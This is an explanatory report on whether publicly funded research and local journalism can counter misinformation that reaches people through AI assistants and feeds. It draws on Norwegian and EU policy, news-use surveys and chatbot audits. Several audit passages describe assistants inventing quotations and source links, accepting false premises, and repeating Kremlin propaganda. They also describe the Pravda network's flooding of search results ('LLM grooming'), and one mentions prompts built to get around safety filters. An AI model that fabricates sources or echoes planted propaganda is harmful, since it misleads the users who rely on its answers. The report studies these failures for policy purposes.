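# Funding national research and local journalism as a defence against AI-mediated misinformation

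## What the argument claims and how people now get information

Some governments, researchers and media organisations argue that a country should pay for its own researchers and independent journalists, so that reliable information about its affairs exists when people ask AI assistants questions or scroll through social media. An AI assistant is a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions, often after searching the web. Officials use the word "resilience" for policies like this, in which the state leaves most false claims legal and tries to make the public harder to mislead. Norway's government set out much of the reasoning in a national strategy in 2025. The European Commission and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, have endorsed parts of it.

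### Five links

The defence works only if five things happen in order:

1. Public money pays for experts and reporters.
2. Those experts and reporters produce reliable material on domestic matters, such as a hospital closure or the effects of a new tax.
3. AI systems and online platforms pick that material up and place it ahead of worse material.
4. People see it.
5. People believe it, and reject false claims that contradict it.

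Any of these can fail while the others hold. A publisher subsidised by a ministry can start avoiding stories the ministry dislikes. A well-funded institute can publish its findings in a form that only specialists read. A newspaper can block the programs that AI companies use to copy web pages, perhaps to protect its subscriptions, and AI assistants will then answer from whatever else they find. A careful article can go unread while its intended audience watches entertainment videos. Someone who does read it may decide that publicly funded journalists cannot be trusted.

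The losses also compound across the five steps. If each step had an 80% chance of working, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The 80% is only an illustration, but compounding is why good evidence for one step, such as evidence that subsidies keep newsrooms open, settles little about the defence as a whole.

However, journalism can reduce misinformation without reaching the people it protects. Oscar Westlund, a journalism scholar with posts in Norway and Sweden, cites research on this in *Fighting Disinformation*, an article for the American Federation of Teachers, a US union. According to that research, the presence of professional fact-checkers in a country can make politicians more cautious about what they claim in debates. A politician who drops a false claim for fear of exposure spares everyone who would have heard it,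 including people who never read a newspaper.

### Misinformation and its three routes

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive. Official usage varies a little. *Purpose and background*, the opening chapter of the Norwegian Government's 2025 strategy, uses "misinformation" only for errors that people pass on without meaning to mislead. The wider sense is more useful for discussing AI, since a voter with the wrong polling date has the same problem whether a propagandist spread it or a chatbot made it up.

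AI-mediated misinformation is misinformation that reaches people through AI assistants' answers, AI-generated content or algorithmic feeds. Public funding affects each route differently.

An AI assistant can go wrong in two ways. Its language model can generate a fluent falsehood with no source behind it (a hallucination), or its retrieval step, which searches for documents and selects those to base the answer on, can pick bad sources. The Norwegian Ministry of Culture and Equality's *Strategy for Strengthening Resilience to Disinformation (2025–2030)* covers both dangers. On bad sources, it cites a 2025 report by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, on how the volume of Russian propaganda online had led chatbots to repeat it, often as if it came from a credible source. New research and reporting should help most with retrieval, because an assistant cannot cite an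 investigation that nobody carried out, and its search will return poor sources on a topic where little reliable material exists (a data void).

AI-generated content is text, sound, images or video that someone makes with AI and then circulates through ordinary channels. It is cheap to make. The ministry cites a Wall Street Journal article whose author built a self-running propaganda site for $105. Some fakes imitate the journalism that the policy would fund. In 2023 investigators exposed Viking United News, a supposed Norwegian online newspaper that mixed Chinese propaganda with articles stolen from real outlets. It is less clear how much such material changes minds. Romania annulled its 2024 election over foreign influence operations on TikTok that used AI-generated content, fake accounts and influencers. Yet Norway's Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and Elections found that generative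 AI had less impact than feared in the 2024 elections it examined, and the ministry concedes that effects on results are hard to measure. Public money can pay people to expose fakes, but it does not stop others from making them.

Social media and video feeds are different, because AI need not have written anything in them. Software ranks posts largely by how likely each user is to react to them or keep watching, so a false story that makes people angry can rank above an accurate but dull one. *Strengthen editorial media*, the Norwegian Government's chapter on the press, adds that several large platforms have restricted the reach of news articles because these attract less engagement than entertainment or friends' posts. A reliable article may well exist but go unseen in these feeds, and paying for a second one would not help much.

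### Norway's strategy

Norwegian officials begin from a limit on what the state may do. They call it "neither possible nor desirable to prohibit falsehoods", and they hold that nobody can legislate resilience into being. Article 100 of the Norwegian constitution does, however, oblige the authorities to facilitate open and enlightened public debate, and the government reads this as a duty to maintain channels and institutions through which people can speak and find information. The strategy runs until 2030, concentrates on prevention, and has five priority areas:

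- Critical media literacy, meaning people's ability to judge for themselves whether information, images and videos deserve trust. Schools, libraries and the national media regulator carry most of this work.
- Platform accountability. The government wants to bring the EU's Digital Services Act, which obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to public debate, into Norwegian law and to give regulators the means to enforce it.
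- Editorial media, which are news organisations in which a named editor is responsible for what appears.
- The knowledge base, meaning research on how disinformation spreads in Norway and what it does to public debate.
- Coordination between government agencies.

The case for funding editorial media is that access to verified, balanced and timely information makes the public less vulnerable to influence, and that newsrooms with less money have less capacity to check facts. According to the Norwegian Government, global companies earned roughly three times as much from advertising in Norway in 2023 as Norwegian newspapers did, and subscriptions have made up only part of the newspapers' lost advertising income. The government therefore plans to review the level and design of its media grants for 2027–2030.

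The case for research also has two parts, which the Norwegian Government sets out in *Strengthen the knowledge base*. Officials compare the scientific method to a vaccine because people who know that a claim must survive testing are harder to fool. They also argue that a state which does not understand how disinformation spreads will adopt excessive or useless countermeasures. Most of the concrete spending follows from the second reason. The Research Council of Norway has allocated over NOK 150 million to projects on disinformation, most of it to MediaFutures, a media technology centre affiliated with the University of Bergen.

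That is narrower than the argument its broader advocates make. A country that wants reliable answers about its own floods, schools or vaccines needs hydrologists, education researchers and epidemiologists as well as scholars of disinformation. The strategy's closest proposal is to extend support for Norwegian-language open-access journals to more disciplines. It also notes that Norwegian researchers spent only around 5 per cent of their working hours communicating research, according to a 2021 survey, because hiring and promotion reward other things.

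Westlund makes the broad version of the argument most directly in the AFT article. He grants that reactive work, such as debunking a false story once it circulates, is necessary, but thinks it insufficient. He describes the core of Norway's approach as "proactive, enduring support for knowledge and expertise", in which he includes press subsidies, tuition-free universities, academic freedom, research grants and media literacy. His most telling example is the funding of fact-checkers. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would wind down its payments to outside fact-checkers, starting in the United States. Sweden's only fact-checking organisation, Källkritikbyrån, got most of its funding from Meta. Norway's Faktisk, which belongs to a group of large news companies and the public broadcaster NRK, got 0.3 per cent of its 2023 revenue from the same programme.

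AI assistants are a small part of the strategy. The ministry notes that Norwegian publishers have signed agreements with AI companies that use their content, and thinks it is too early to know the effects. It has also asked the National Library to train Norwegian and Sámi language models, partly as an alternative to American and Chinese ones. The strategy is therefore strongest on paying for reporting and research, and on teaching people to judge what they read. Foreign companies and European law will mostly determine whether ChatGPT or TikTok shows Norwegian material to Norwegians.

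Norway is also a poor place to test the theory. It has topped the World Press Freedom Index for nine years running, its citizens trust one another and their institutions, and they are among the most willing in the world to pay for online news. Any of these might explain why the Norwegian public is resilient. The government itself writes that it needs to know more about what works in Norway to find the most effective measures.

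### The OECD and the European Union

The OECD made similar recommendations a little earlier. In *Facts not Fakes*, it defined societal resilience as a society's ability to understand, resist and recover from threats in the information space, and urged governments to invest in media literacy, non-partisan public communication and research. Another strand of the same work covers OECD support for a diverse and independent media sector, with an emphasis on local journalism. Member governments turned the framework into a formal standard, the *Recommendation of the Council on Information Integrity* (2025), which the OECD Council adopted on 17 December 2024.

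The European Commission's *European Democracy Shield*, a policy paper of 12 November 2025, comes closer to the argument about AI. Its new measures aim to protect the information space, strengthen elections and free media, and build society's resilience. It also announces a European Centre for Democratic Resilience to share warnings between countries. The Commission observes that citizens increasingly rely on platforms, and lately on generative AI, to form their opinions, and that algorithms often favour sensational content over substantiated information. It adds that the closure of local outlets has created "news deserts", places with no local news organisation or almost none, and that this can leave residents more exposed to disinformation. Two weeks before the paper appeared, 29 states, including Brazil, Ghana and Ukraine, committed to stronger joint action for information integrity and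 independent media, according to Agence Europe's *29 States commit to strengthening support for integrity of information*.

### Where people get their news

How much the defence can achieve depends on where people get their information. The broadest evidence comes from the *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), published by the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford. It draws on an online survey of 97,520 people in 48 markets, about 2,000 in each. For the first time, social media and video networks were the most widely used source of news, at 54% of respondents, ahead of television (52%) and news organisations' own websites and apps (51%).

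Social and video networks have only recently overtaken television and news sites as a source of news, and their lead is narrow. They lead mainly because use of television and news sites for news has fallen by 13 and 12 percentage points since 2020, while use of the networks has stayed largely stable. Much of what people see on the networks still comes from established newsrooms. It is more worrying for the defence that 12% of respondents now get news only from social and video networks, double the share in 2020.

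AI chatbots are a smaller channel. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, with no increase in the United States, Britain, France or Germany, and that only 1% of people call AI their main source. People who use chatbots for news tend to follow it closely already; 38% are "news lovers", the survey's most engaged group, against 22% of all respondents. So for now, chatbots mostly reach people who can check them against other sources, while feeds reach many people without other sources.

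The 10% probably understates the role of AI, though. The question covered only standalone chatbots, not the AI summaries that now appear above many search results. It was also limited to news, so it missed people who ask a chatbot about a pension rule or a vaccine. An earlier survey by the institute found that weekly use of generative AI for any purpose rose from 18% to 34% across six markets between 2024 and 2025.

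About a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a news source is, relying on the assistant for part of the judgement that media literacy lessons try to teach. Of all those who use chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often click through to the original source, though people tend to overstate such habits in surveys. Because so few people use chatbots for news, this amounts to 4% of all respondents, compared with 19% who regularly click through from search.

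These habits differ sharply by age. Among people aged 18 to 24, 52% name social media, video networks or AI chatbots as their main way of getting news, 32 percentage points more than the next most popular source. Television still leads among people aged 45 and over. Chatbot use for news falls from 17% in the youngest group to 5% in the oldest, though it grew fastest among those aged 25 to 34. Younger people may not return to older media as they age, since 56% of the 18-to-24-year-olds who had not read a newspaper in the past week had never read one regularly. Norway shows the same pattern despite its strong press. Nearly half of Norwegians aged 16 to 24 do not use radio, television or newspapers for news, and those who see newspaper content on social media may not recognise where it came from. Young Norwegians also say they find it relatively easy to tell true information from false online.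 The Norwegian Ministry of Culture and Equality regards this confidence as a vulnerability in itself.

### Whom people trust

Only 37% of respondents trust most news most of the time, the lowest share since the Reuters Institute began measuring in 2015. That share had been 40% for three years, and it fell in 29 of the 48 markets. It is 25% in the United States and 15% among Americans on the political right. The share concerned about what is real and what is fake online rose to 62%.

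These numbers look bad for any policy that relies on people believing journalists, but part of the fall may come from changes in where people get news. Respondents trust news on social media (22%) and from chatbots (20%) far less than news in general, so overall trust falls as people move to those channels, even if no newsroom has become less reliable. The survey partly supports this explanation, since in the five countries where overall trust fell most, it fell much further than trust in any individual news brand. A publicly funded newsroom might therefore keep the trust of people who know it but benefit little from that trust when its work appears in a feed where readers don't recognise the source.

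Among people who use chatbots, 44% trust the news they provide, compared with 17% of people who do not use them. The survey cannot show whether using chatbots increases trust or whether people use them because they already trust them. Either way, the people most likely to get a wrong answer from a chatbot are also the most inclined to believe it.

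## How AI assistants choose sources and what they do when good ones are missing

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a chatbot was asked, in Hindi, what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service, part of a large publicly funded newsroom, had published an article giving the figure as 7%. The chatbot instead answered 10–12%, using English-language shipping reports.

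### From question to answer

If an assistant does not search the web, it answers from its training text, which ends months before the product reaches users. Suzgun and colleagues switched search off and asked several chatbots about the previous day's North American news, with five possible answers to each question. The chatbots got 51–61% right, compared with 89–97% when search was on. Random guessing would have scored 20%.

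If the assistant does search, it first rewrites the question. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Web search in Latin America* that a language model can turn one long conversational request into several separate searches. A query that drops the name of the town or the date will bring back stories about other towns and other years, and one that switches from Hindi to English will bring back English pages. Mistakes in the user's question can also carry over into the search.

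Most assistants send the rewritten query to a search engine and receive a ranked list of pages, rather than keeping their own index of the web. If the search engine has not indexed a page, or ranks it far down, the assistant will probably never find it. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that search engines index pages in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, less thoroughly than pages in other scripts, and have trouble matching Hindi names with their various spellings in Latin letters.

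The assistant then picks documents from the list, sometimes reordering them by its own criteria, such as a preference for certain trusted sites. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, documented many bad picks in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint project with the BBC. Microsoft's Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article to report that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Perplexity drew partly on a satirical Radio France column to explain why people dislike Tesla, without saying that the column was satire. ChatGPT and Copilot both used a Czech site that the Czech army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation.

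Even when the search finds the right document, the model can change its meaning while writing the answer. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. In fact, the scientists had recorded 219 events, had enough information to study 29, and found an effect in 25 of those. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity altered one quotation from a trade union leader and invented two others.

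Finally, assistants do not always show where their answers came from. Google's Gemini gave the Canadian broadcaster CBC an account of the Los Angeles fires "according to CBC News", but none of its five links went to CBC. Norway's public broadcaster NRK found that Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced plausible links to pages that did not exist. Some of the invented links in the study pointed to the broadcasters' own sites, and NRK worried that on divisive subjects readers would think it had quietly deleted a story. In a BBC survey published alongside the EBU's report, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

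Links are also a poor guide to accuracy. When Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots, GPT-5 cited at least one web page in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth for accuracy. The researchers found no significant relationship between citing sources and being right, although six chatbots are too few to detect a weak one.

### Tests on the day's news

On each of 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues collected the top 15 stories from six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model wrote 25 multiple-choice questions a day from each service's stories, 2,100 in all. Each question asked for a detail, such as where peace talks would resume or when one district of Ankara split from another. The wrong options were plausible, so a chatbot that had found a similar story instead of the right one would often choose a wrong answer.

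The researchers asked six chatbots every question with web search on. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Chatbots have improved quickly. On an earlier benchmark of English news quiz questions, the best systems scored around 60% in 2022 and a little over 80% in 2024.

Multiple-choice tests overstate a chatbot's accuracy because the right answer is always among the options. Using questions from a single day in April, the researchers removed the options and had three language models grade the replies. Average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%, with a drop of 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o mini. Real users do not supply options, and they often phrase questions more loosely than researchers do, so the lower figure is a better estimate of the accuracy they would get on this kind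 of question. But few people ask a chatbot something as obscure as when a district of Ankara gained its independence, and many everyday questions about the news are easier.

Accuracy was 89–91% for five of the six services but 79% for Hindi, the language on which every chatbot did worst. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but failed to find the Hindi articles. English Wikipedia supplied 3.1% of the citations for Hindi questions, more than any Hindi outlet. Aaj Tak, the most cited outlet publishing mainly in Hindi, supplied 2.2%. Products from all four companies made similar wrong substitutions, which suggests that the weakness lies in the search systems and not in any one model.

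Two features of the test probably widened the gap. The researchers sent all their queries from servers in the United States, which may have led search engines to favour English pages. BBC Hindi also ran more local, transport and education stories than the other services, and chatbots do badly on such stories in every language. Hindi still trailed when Suzgun and colleagues compared stories on the same topic. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish came within about two points of English, so chatbots can do well in languages other than English. But all six languages have at least tens of millions of speakers, so the test gives little evidence about smaller languages such as Norwegian or Estonian.

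The most useful result for the funding argument is that most errors came from failing to find the right source. Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to sort all 1,497 wrong answers into categories, and retrieval problems accounted for 71.5% of them. In 38.8% of the wrong answers, the search had failed to return relevant material, and in 32.7% it had returned a source on the same topic with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the correct source, so an assistant that finds a good article will usually report it correctly.

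Some of these "errors" are disagreements between sources. The researchers scored answers against the facts in the BBC's stories, and the English shipping reports may have counted sailors in a different year or by a different definition. A user who hears 10–12% has heard the international figure, which is not necessarily false, though they might have wanted the one in their own country's news.

The test also does not show what assistants do when nobody has covered a subject, because every question came from a published BBC story. It does support the case for having several newsrooms cover the same events. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, which restricts AI companies' access to its site, but still answered 90.4% of questions correctly because other outlets had reported the same facts. Retrieval failures clustered around village-level incidents, local administration and people few outlets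 mention, where a chatbot that misses one article may have no other source.

Chatbots did far worse when the question contained a mistake. Over four days the researchers altered a detail in questions from the US and Canada service. One question, about a deadly avalanche near Lake Tahoe, asked who made up the group of six survivors, although the details given described the nine victims. Each question had six options, including one saying there was insufficient information. Four chatbots that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones, where guessing would have scored 17%. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false premises but chose the right option only 46% of the time.

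More reporting would not have prevented these failures, since the true story was already online. The assistants looked for material that fitted the user's version of events instead of checking it. The test was small, however, with 100 questions per chatbot, all in English and written by a language model to mislead. Real users misremember things too, but nobody knows how often their mistakes mislead a chatbot.

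### Answers judged by journalists

The EBU's results look much worse. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Audiences had asked these questions, which included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Some broadcasters added questions about their own countries. The journalists rated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion.

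Of the 2,709 answers to the common questions, 45% had a significant issue. The most frequent was poor sourcing (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, and the other three assistants in 30–37%. Assistants had the most trouble with questions that were about developing stories or involved a lot of detail. They also gave outdated facts. Three named Francis as the current Pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died.

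The 45% figure should be discounted somewhat. Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material "where possible", which ordinary users rarely add. The EBU suggests that this wording may explain why Gemini so often credited a broadcaster without linking to it. The journalists judging the answers were also assessing how assistants had treated their own employers' work, and the EBU was using the results to press for regulation. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and some of that spread may reflect how strict the journalists were. The accuracy figure is more reliable, because all four assistants fell between 18% and 22% and a request for particular sources should not make an assistant get a date wrong.

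Chatbots scored above 90% in one study and gave faulty answers close to half the time in the other, but the two studies measured different things. Suzgun and colleagues checked whether a chatbot picked out a single fact. The EBU's journalists judged whole replies, often to questions with no agreed answer, and counted a reply as faulty if it had one serious fault of any kind. A reply with the correct death toll could still fail because it credited the toll to the wrong broadcaster. Without multiple-choice options, the chatbots in Suzgun and colleagues' study got about 29% of answers wrong, compared with the EBU's 20% for inaccuracy, although Suzgun and colleagues' questions were harder.

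The products had also changed. The EBU tested ChatGPT on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, while Suzgun and colleagues mostly used models a generation newer. In a similar test in December 2024, the BBC found significant issues in 51% of answers, and six months later it found them in 37%. Each test covered a few hundred answers. The BBC's figure for inaccuracy fell less, from 31% to 25%.

It is unclear whether the improvement has continued. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reported that the EBU and its members wanted to repeat the study on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported that the EBU was still relying on the October 2025 figures when it called for new rules at a UN event in July 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since both studies.

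### Data voids and Russian propaganda

Researchers first applied the term "data void" to search engines, which return the best pages they have on a poorly covered topic even when none is good. An AI assistant turns the same pages into a confident paragraph, which can make dubious sources harder to notice than they would be in a list of links.

Assistants have also become less likely to decline to answer. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, found that chatbots did not answer 31% of its prompts about false news claims in August 2024, but answered all of them a year later. It links the change to live web search. In the EBU's study, assistants refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions that its members asked. So a user who asks about a poorly covered subject will now usually get an answer of some kind.

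Some gaps in reliable reporting last only hours or days. In its June 2025 audit, NewsGuard (2025) found that chatbots repeated a false claim or gave no answer 40% of the time. It explained that reliable reports on that month's breaking news were often scarce or appeared later than false ones. For similar reasons, assistants answering questions about the Myanmar earthquake repeated an early forecast of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths without explaining that it was a forecast. A newsroom with reporters on hand can close such gaps by publishing sooner.

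The main dispute is about gaps in good sources that propagandists use. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in dozens of languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network and found that the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of answers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard concluded that the network was flooding search results and web crawlers to distort what chatbots say, a tactic now known as LLM grooming. The German broadcaster DW adds that the other answers either gave the correct facts, which happened in less than half of all cases, or declined to answer. Some prompts imitated a person trying to get a chatbot to repeat the claim.

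Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubted both the number and the explanation. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts, had used obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and had included in its count some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In April 2025 they entered each of 13 prompts into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three covered well-known falsehoods that the press had debunked, and five matched specific stories found only on Pravda sites.

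Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) linked to the Pravda network. Only four used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Most of the others added a warning, although about a third presented the Pravda story as one side of "conflicting reports". Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if Russia had succeeded in contaminating the models, Pravda links would appear in answers to all sorts of questions. But nearly all of them appeared in answers to the narrow prompts, where mainstream coverage was missing. They therefore blamed data voids and recommended, among other things, more support for quality journalism and academic research to fill them.

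Alyukov and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this part of the funding argument, but it is limited. They collected 416 chatbot answers from only 13 prompts, all in English and all submitted on one day, and they call the work preliminary. They used some of NewsGuard's prompts and still found far fewer false answers than NewsGuard did, so the choice of prompts cannot fully explain the difference. The two teams also tested different sets of chatbots and counted answers differently.

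The two explanations overlap more than the paper's title suggests. If someone invents a secret laboratory in Armenia, no honest reporter will have covered it, and for a while the only pages about it will be false. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids on purpose. Better-funded newsrooms can fill such a void only after somebody notices the story and publishes a rebuttal. They may do more good by having already reported thoroughly on the country's real laboratories, so that a search engine has other pages to return.

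Later audits leave it unclear how often chatbots repeat false claims. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported a rate of 20% across 11 chatbots. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported 35% across ten chatbots a month later, up from 18% in August 2024. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reported more than 28%, but tested only ten false claims, so a couple of unusually persuasive ones could change the result substantially. The rates vary too much between months to show a trend.

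Chatbots did better in a more recent test. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with two NewsGuard researchers to write 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods that had first appeared since December 2025. The chatbots did "surprisingly well". NPR was more worried about the AI summaries at the top of some search results, which many people see without having chosen to use an AI product.

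Fewer tests have been done outside English, and their results are less reassuring. In January 2025 NewsGuard tested chatbots on ten false claims in seven languages, and they confirmed the claims in just over a quarter of 2,100 answers, DW reports. NORDIS, a network of Nordic researchers and fact-checkers, found that popular chatbots working in Finnish, Danish, Swedish and Norwegian linked to Pravda sites without warning users that the EU had banned the outlets behind the stories. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine, some neutral and some slanted. The chatbots often cited sources tied to the Russian state, according to Odessa Journal's *AI is advancing Russian propaganda narratives in Europe*. The work from Manchester and Bern shows that an answer can link to a propaganda site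 without repeating its claims, but Alyukov and colleagues tested only in English, the language with the most material to crowd such sites out.

### Domestic sources that assistants pass over

The case for funding also depends on assistants using the good material a country produces. Kerche and colleagues tested something close to this in nine Latin American countries. They turned each of 1,901 news events from April and May 2025 into a question and sent the questions to three search engines (Google, Bing and Yahoo) and four language models with web search (from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity). They varied the language and the user's apparent location to imitate a local resident, a tourist, an emigrant in the United States and a foreigner there, making 49,207 requests in total.

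When a local resident asked in the local language, only 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned were from that country. The share was lower for language models, by between 3.6 percentage points (GPT-4o mini) and 11.6 points (Perplexity), which leaves roughly 30–38%. The search engines found the additional local outlets, so those outlets had published something that the assistants did not use. Still, most of the tilt towards foreign news was already present in the search results. A government that wants its own press to appear in AI answers would therefore need to consider search engines such as Google as well as AI companies such as OpenAI.

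Kerche and colleagues also measured how often a system returns to the same outlets. For any two answers, with sets of outlets S₁ and S₂, they divided the number of outlets in common by the product of the sizes of the two sets:

|S₁ ∩ S₂| / (|S₁| × |S₂|)

The researchers measured the overlap between two answers as the chance that an outlet picked at random from one matches an outlet picked at random from the other. They averaged this over all pairs of answers and took the inverse to get an "effective number" of outlets. A value of 100 means that answers overlap as much as they would if the system drew evenly on 100 outlets. For English questions about a single country, every language model drew on fewer effective outlets than the search engines did. For questions in Spanish, Portuguese or French, the results were mixed, and Grok drew on more.

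The domestic share varied a lot between countries, and only Brazil and Argentina averaged above 50%. It broadly followed the number of web addresses registered under each country's own domain, such as .br or .ar. This gives the funding argument some support, because it suggests that countries which publish more online see more of their own material in answers. But the comparison covers only nine countries, and those with a larger web presence also tend to be bigger and richer.

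The study has other limits. The models were small or old even for 2025, and Kerche and colleagues excluded events with fewer than five mentions in a global news database. Half of the initial sample consisted of each country's most mentioned events, which foreign media had presumably covered heavily, whereas an assistant asked about a town council would have fewer foreign pages to choose from. The researchers also did not check whether the answers were correct, and a Reuters report on a Peruvian election may be as accurate as a Peruvian one.

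A European project found a similar pattern in a smaller language. For its *AI Information Map*, the Media and Journalism Research Center put 20 questions about Hungary, in thousands of different phrasings, to the free versions of ten assistants in Hungarian and English. Hungary's Hungarian-language newsrooms supplied 20.3% of the citations when the question was in Hungarian, but only 3.7% when it was in English. EU institutions, Reuters and Wikipedia all ranked above every Hungarian newsroom. All ten assistants named the news site Telex as reliable when asked which sources to trust, but it accounted for only 2.4% of the sources they used.

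The sources cited also varied by subject. On society, rights and the environment, EU bodies supplied 16.1% of citations. On culture, sport and local life, the most cited sources were the websites of four city governments, ahead of the local press. MJRC attributes this to town halls publishing listings in a form that software can read easily. Someone who asks an assistant what is going on in Szeged is therefore quite likely to get the city government's version.

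Public funding does not guarantee that AI assistants will cite an outlet or treat it as reliable. Assistants rarely used Hungary's public broadcaster as a source, and they warned users about it more than any other source, after years in which Hungary's government had influenced its coverage. In Romania, by contrast, the public radio service for listeners abroad, Radio România Internațional, supplied 3.2% of all citations in MJRC's *AI Information Map* for that country, more than any commercial newsroom publishing in Romanian. It did almost as well in English as in Romanian, and publishing in several languages probably helped. The most cited Romanian outlet was Romania Insider, a small site that publishes in English.

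### How much this matters in ordinary use

Misinformation researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that making false content easier to produce should change little, because most people see little of it and those who want it can already find plenty.

Alyukov and colleagues extend the sceptical case to chatbots. An assistant will pass on Russian disinformation only if someone asks a very specific question on a poorly covered topic and the assistant's safeguards then fail, and few people ask such questions in daily life. Exaggerating the danger also does harm. Russian influence campaigns inflate their own importance to justify their budgets, so alarmed reports help them, and public anxiety about disinformation can lower trust in accurate news and increase support for repressive laws. A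 country that justified journalism grants by warning people that disinformation is everywhere might damage the trust the grants were meant to protect.

The sceptics are probably right about deliberate propaganda in major languages, and NPR's results are consistent with this. But the argument about demand does not apply well to assistants. It explains why people who avoid dubious websites are fairly safe from them, but someone who asks a chatbot about a pension rule isn't looking for falsehoods and has no reason to expect them. In 2025, the EBU's journalists found significant inaccuracies in a fifth of answers to ordinary questions, and nearly all of the examples they published were plain mistakes rather than propaganda.

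Whether a topic is "narrow" also depends on the audience. A village school closure is an obscure topic for a search engine that covers the whole world, even if it is the parents' most important story of the year. The retrieval failures that Suzgun and colleagues recorded clustered on this sort of subject, although a BBC journalist had written about every one. If data voids are mainly local, the case for filling them by funding local reporting and domestic research is stronger than it would be if the main danger were a foreign campaign. But the same evidence suggests that funders will also have to get the material indexed and ranked.

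Simon's recent work fits this narrower worry. He worked on the Latin American study, which claims that chatbots show people less of their own country's press, not that they spread lies.

Nobody outside the companies has a record of the questions people ask and the answers they get. Researchers or journalists chose the questions in every test described here, so the tests don't show how often an ordinary user receives a wrong answer. That may change in Europe, where the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026. The designation requires OpenAI to assess the risks in how ChatGPT finds and selects sources, and Kerche and colleagues point out that approved researchers can now request the company's data.

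## Why the market pays for too little reporting and research

AI assistants do badly on local stories that only one or two outlets cover. Few outlets cover these stories because reporting them often costs more than a publisher can earn from it, even when the reporting is worth far more to the people it concerns.

### Who pays for a fact

Facts are what economists call public goods. One person's use of a fact does not leave less of it for others, so a thousand residents can all know that their tap water contains lead. It is also hard to keep a fact from people who haven't paid for it. A newspaper can put its article behind a paywall, but subscribers will tell their neighbours, rival outlets will rewrite the story, and an AI assistant may summarise it. Copyright generally protects the wording of an article, not the facts in it.

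Reporting also benefits people who never learn the facts, because fear of exposure may make councillors more careful with public money and can make politicians more careful about what they claim. A better paywall would not help a newspaper earn money from this deterrent effect, because a fraud that never took place leaves it no story to sell.

Suppose a newspaper in a town of 15,000 people could spend €20,000 investigating why the council overpaid for a new school (the example and its numbers are invented). The findings would be worth an average of €3 to each resident, or €45,000 in total, so the investigation would leave the town €25,000 better off. But most residents expect to hear the main points for free, and only 3,000 would pay for the story, at €4 each. The newspaper would take in €12,000, which is €8,000 less than the investigation costs, so it doesn't investigate.

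If half of those 3,000 people decide that an AI summary is enough, the newspaper's income would be €6,000 and its loss €14,000. The investigation would still be worth at least €45,000 to the town, and perhaps more, because summaries would bring the findings to people who never read the paper. But the newspaper won't investigate at that loss, so there will be no findings to summarise.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) point out in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* that people sometimes spend too much on information, for example when several traders each pay to learn the same thing a moment before the others. Ten reporters at one football press conference may be a similar case. The argument for public money is strongest where many people each gain a little from information and nobody gains much from knowing it first, as with most council accounts and school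 statistics.

### Lost advertising and lost visits

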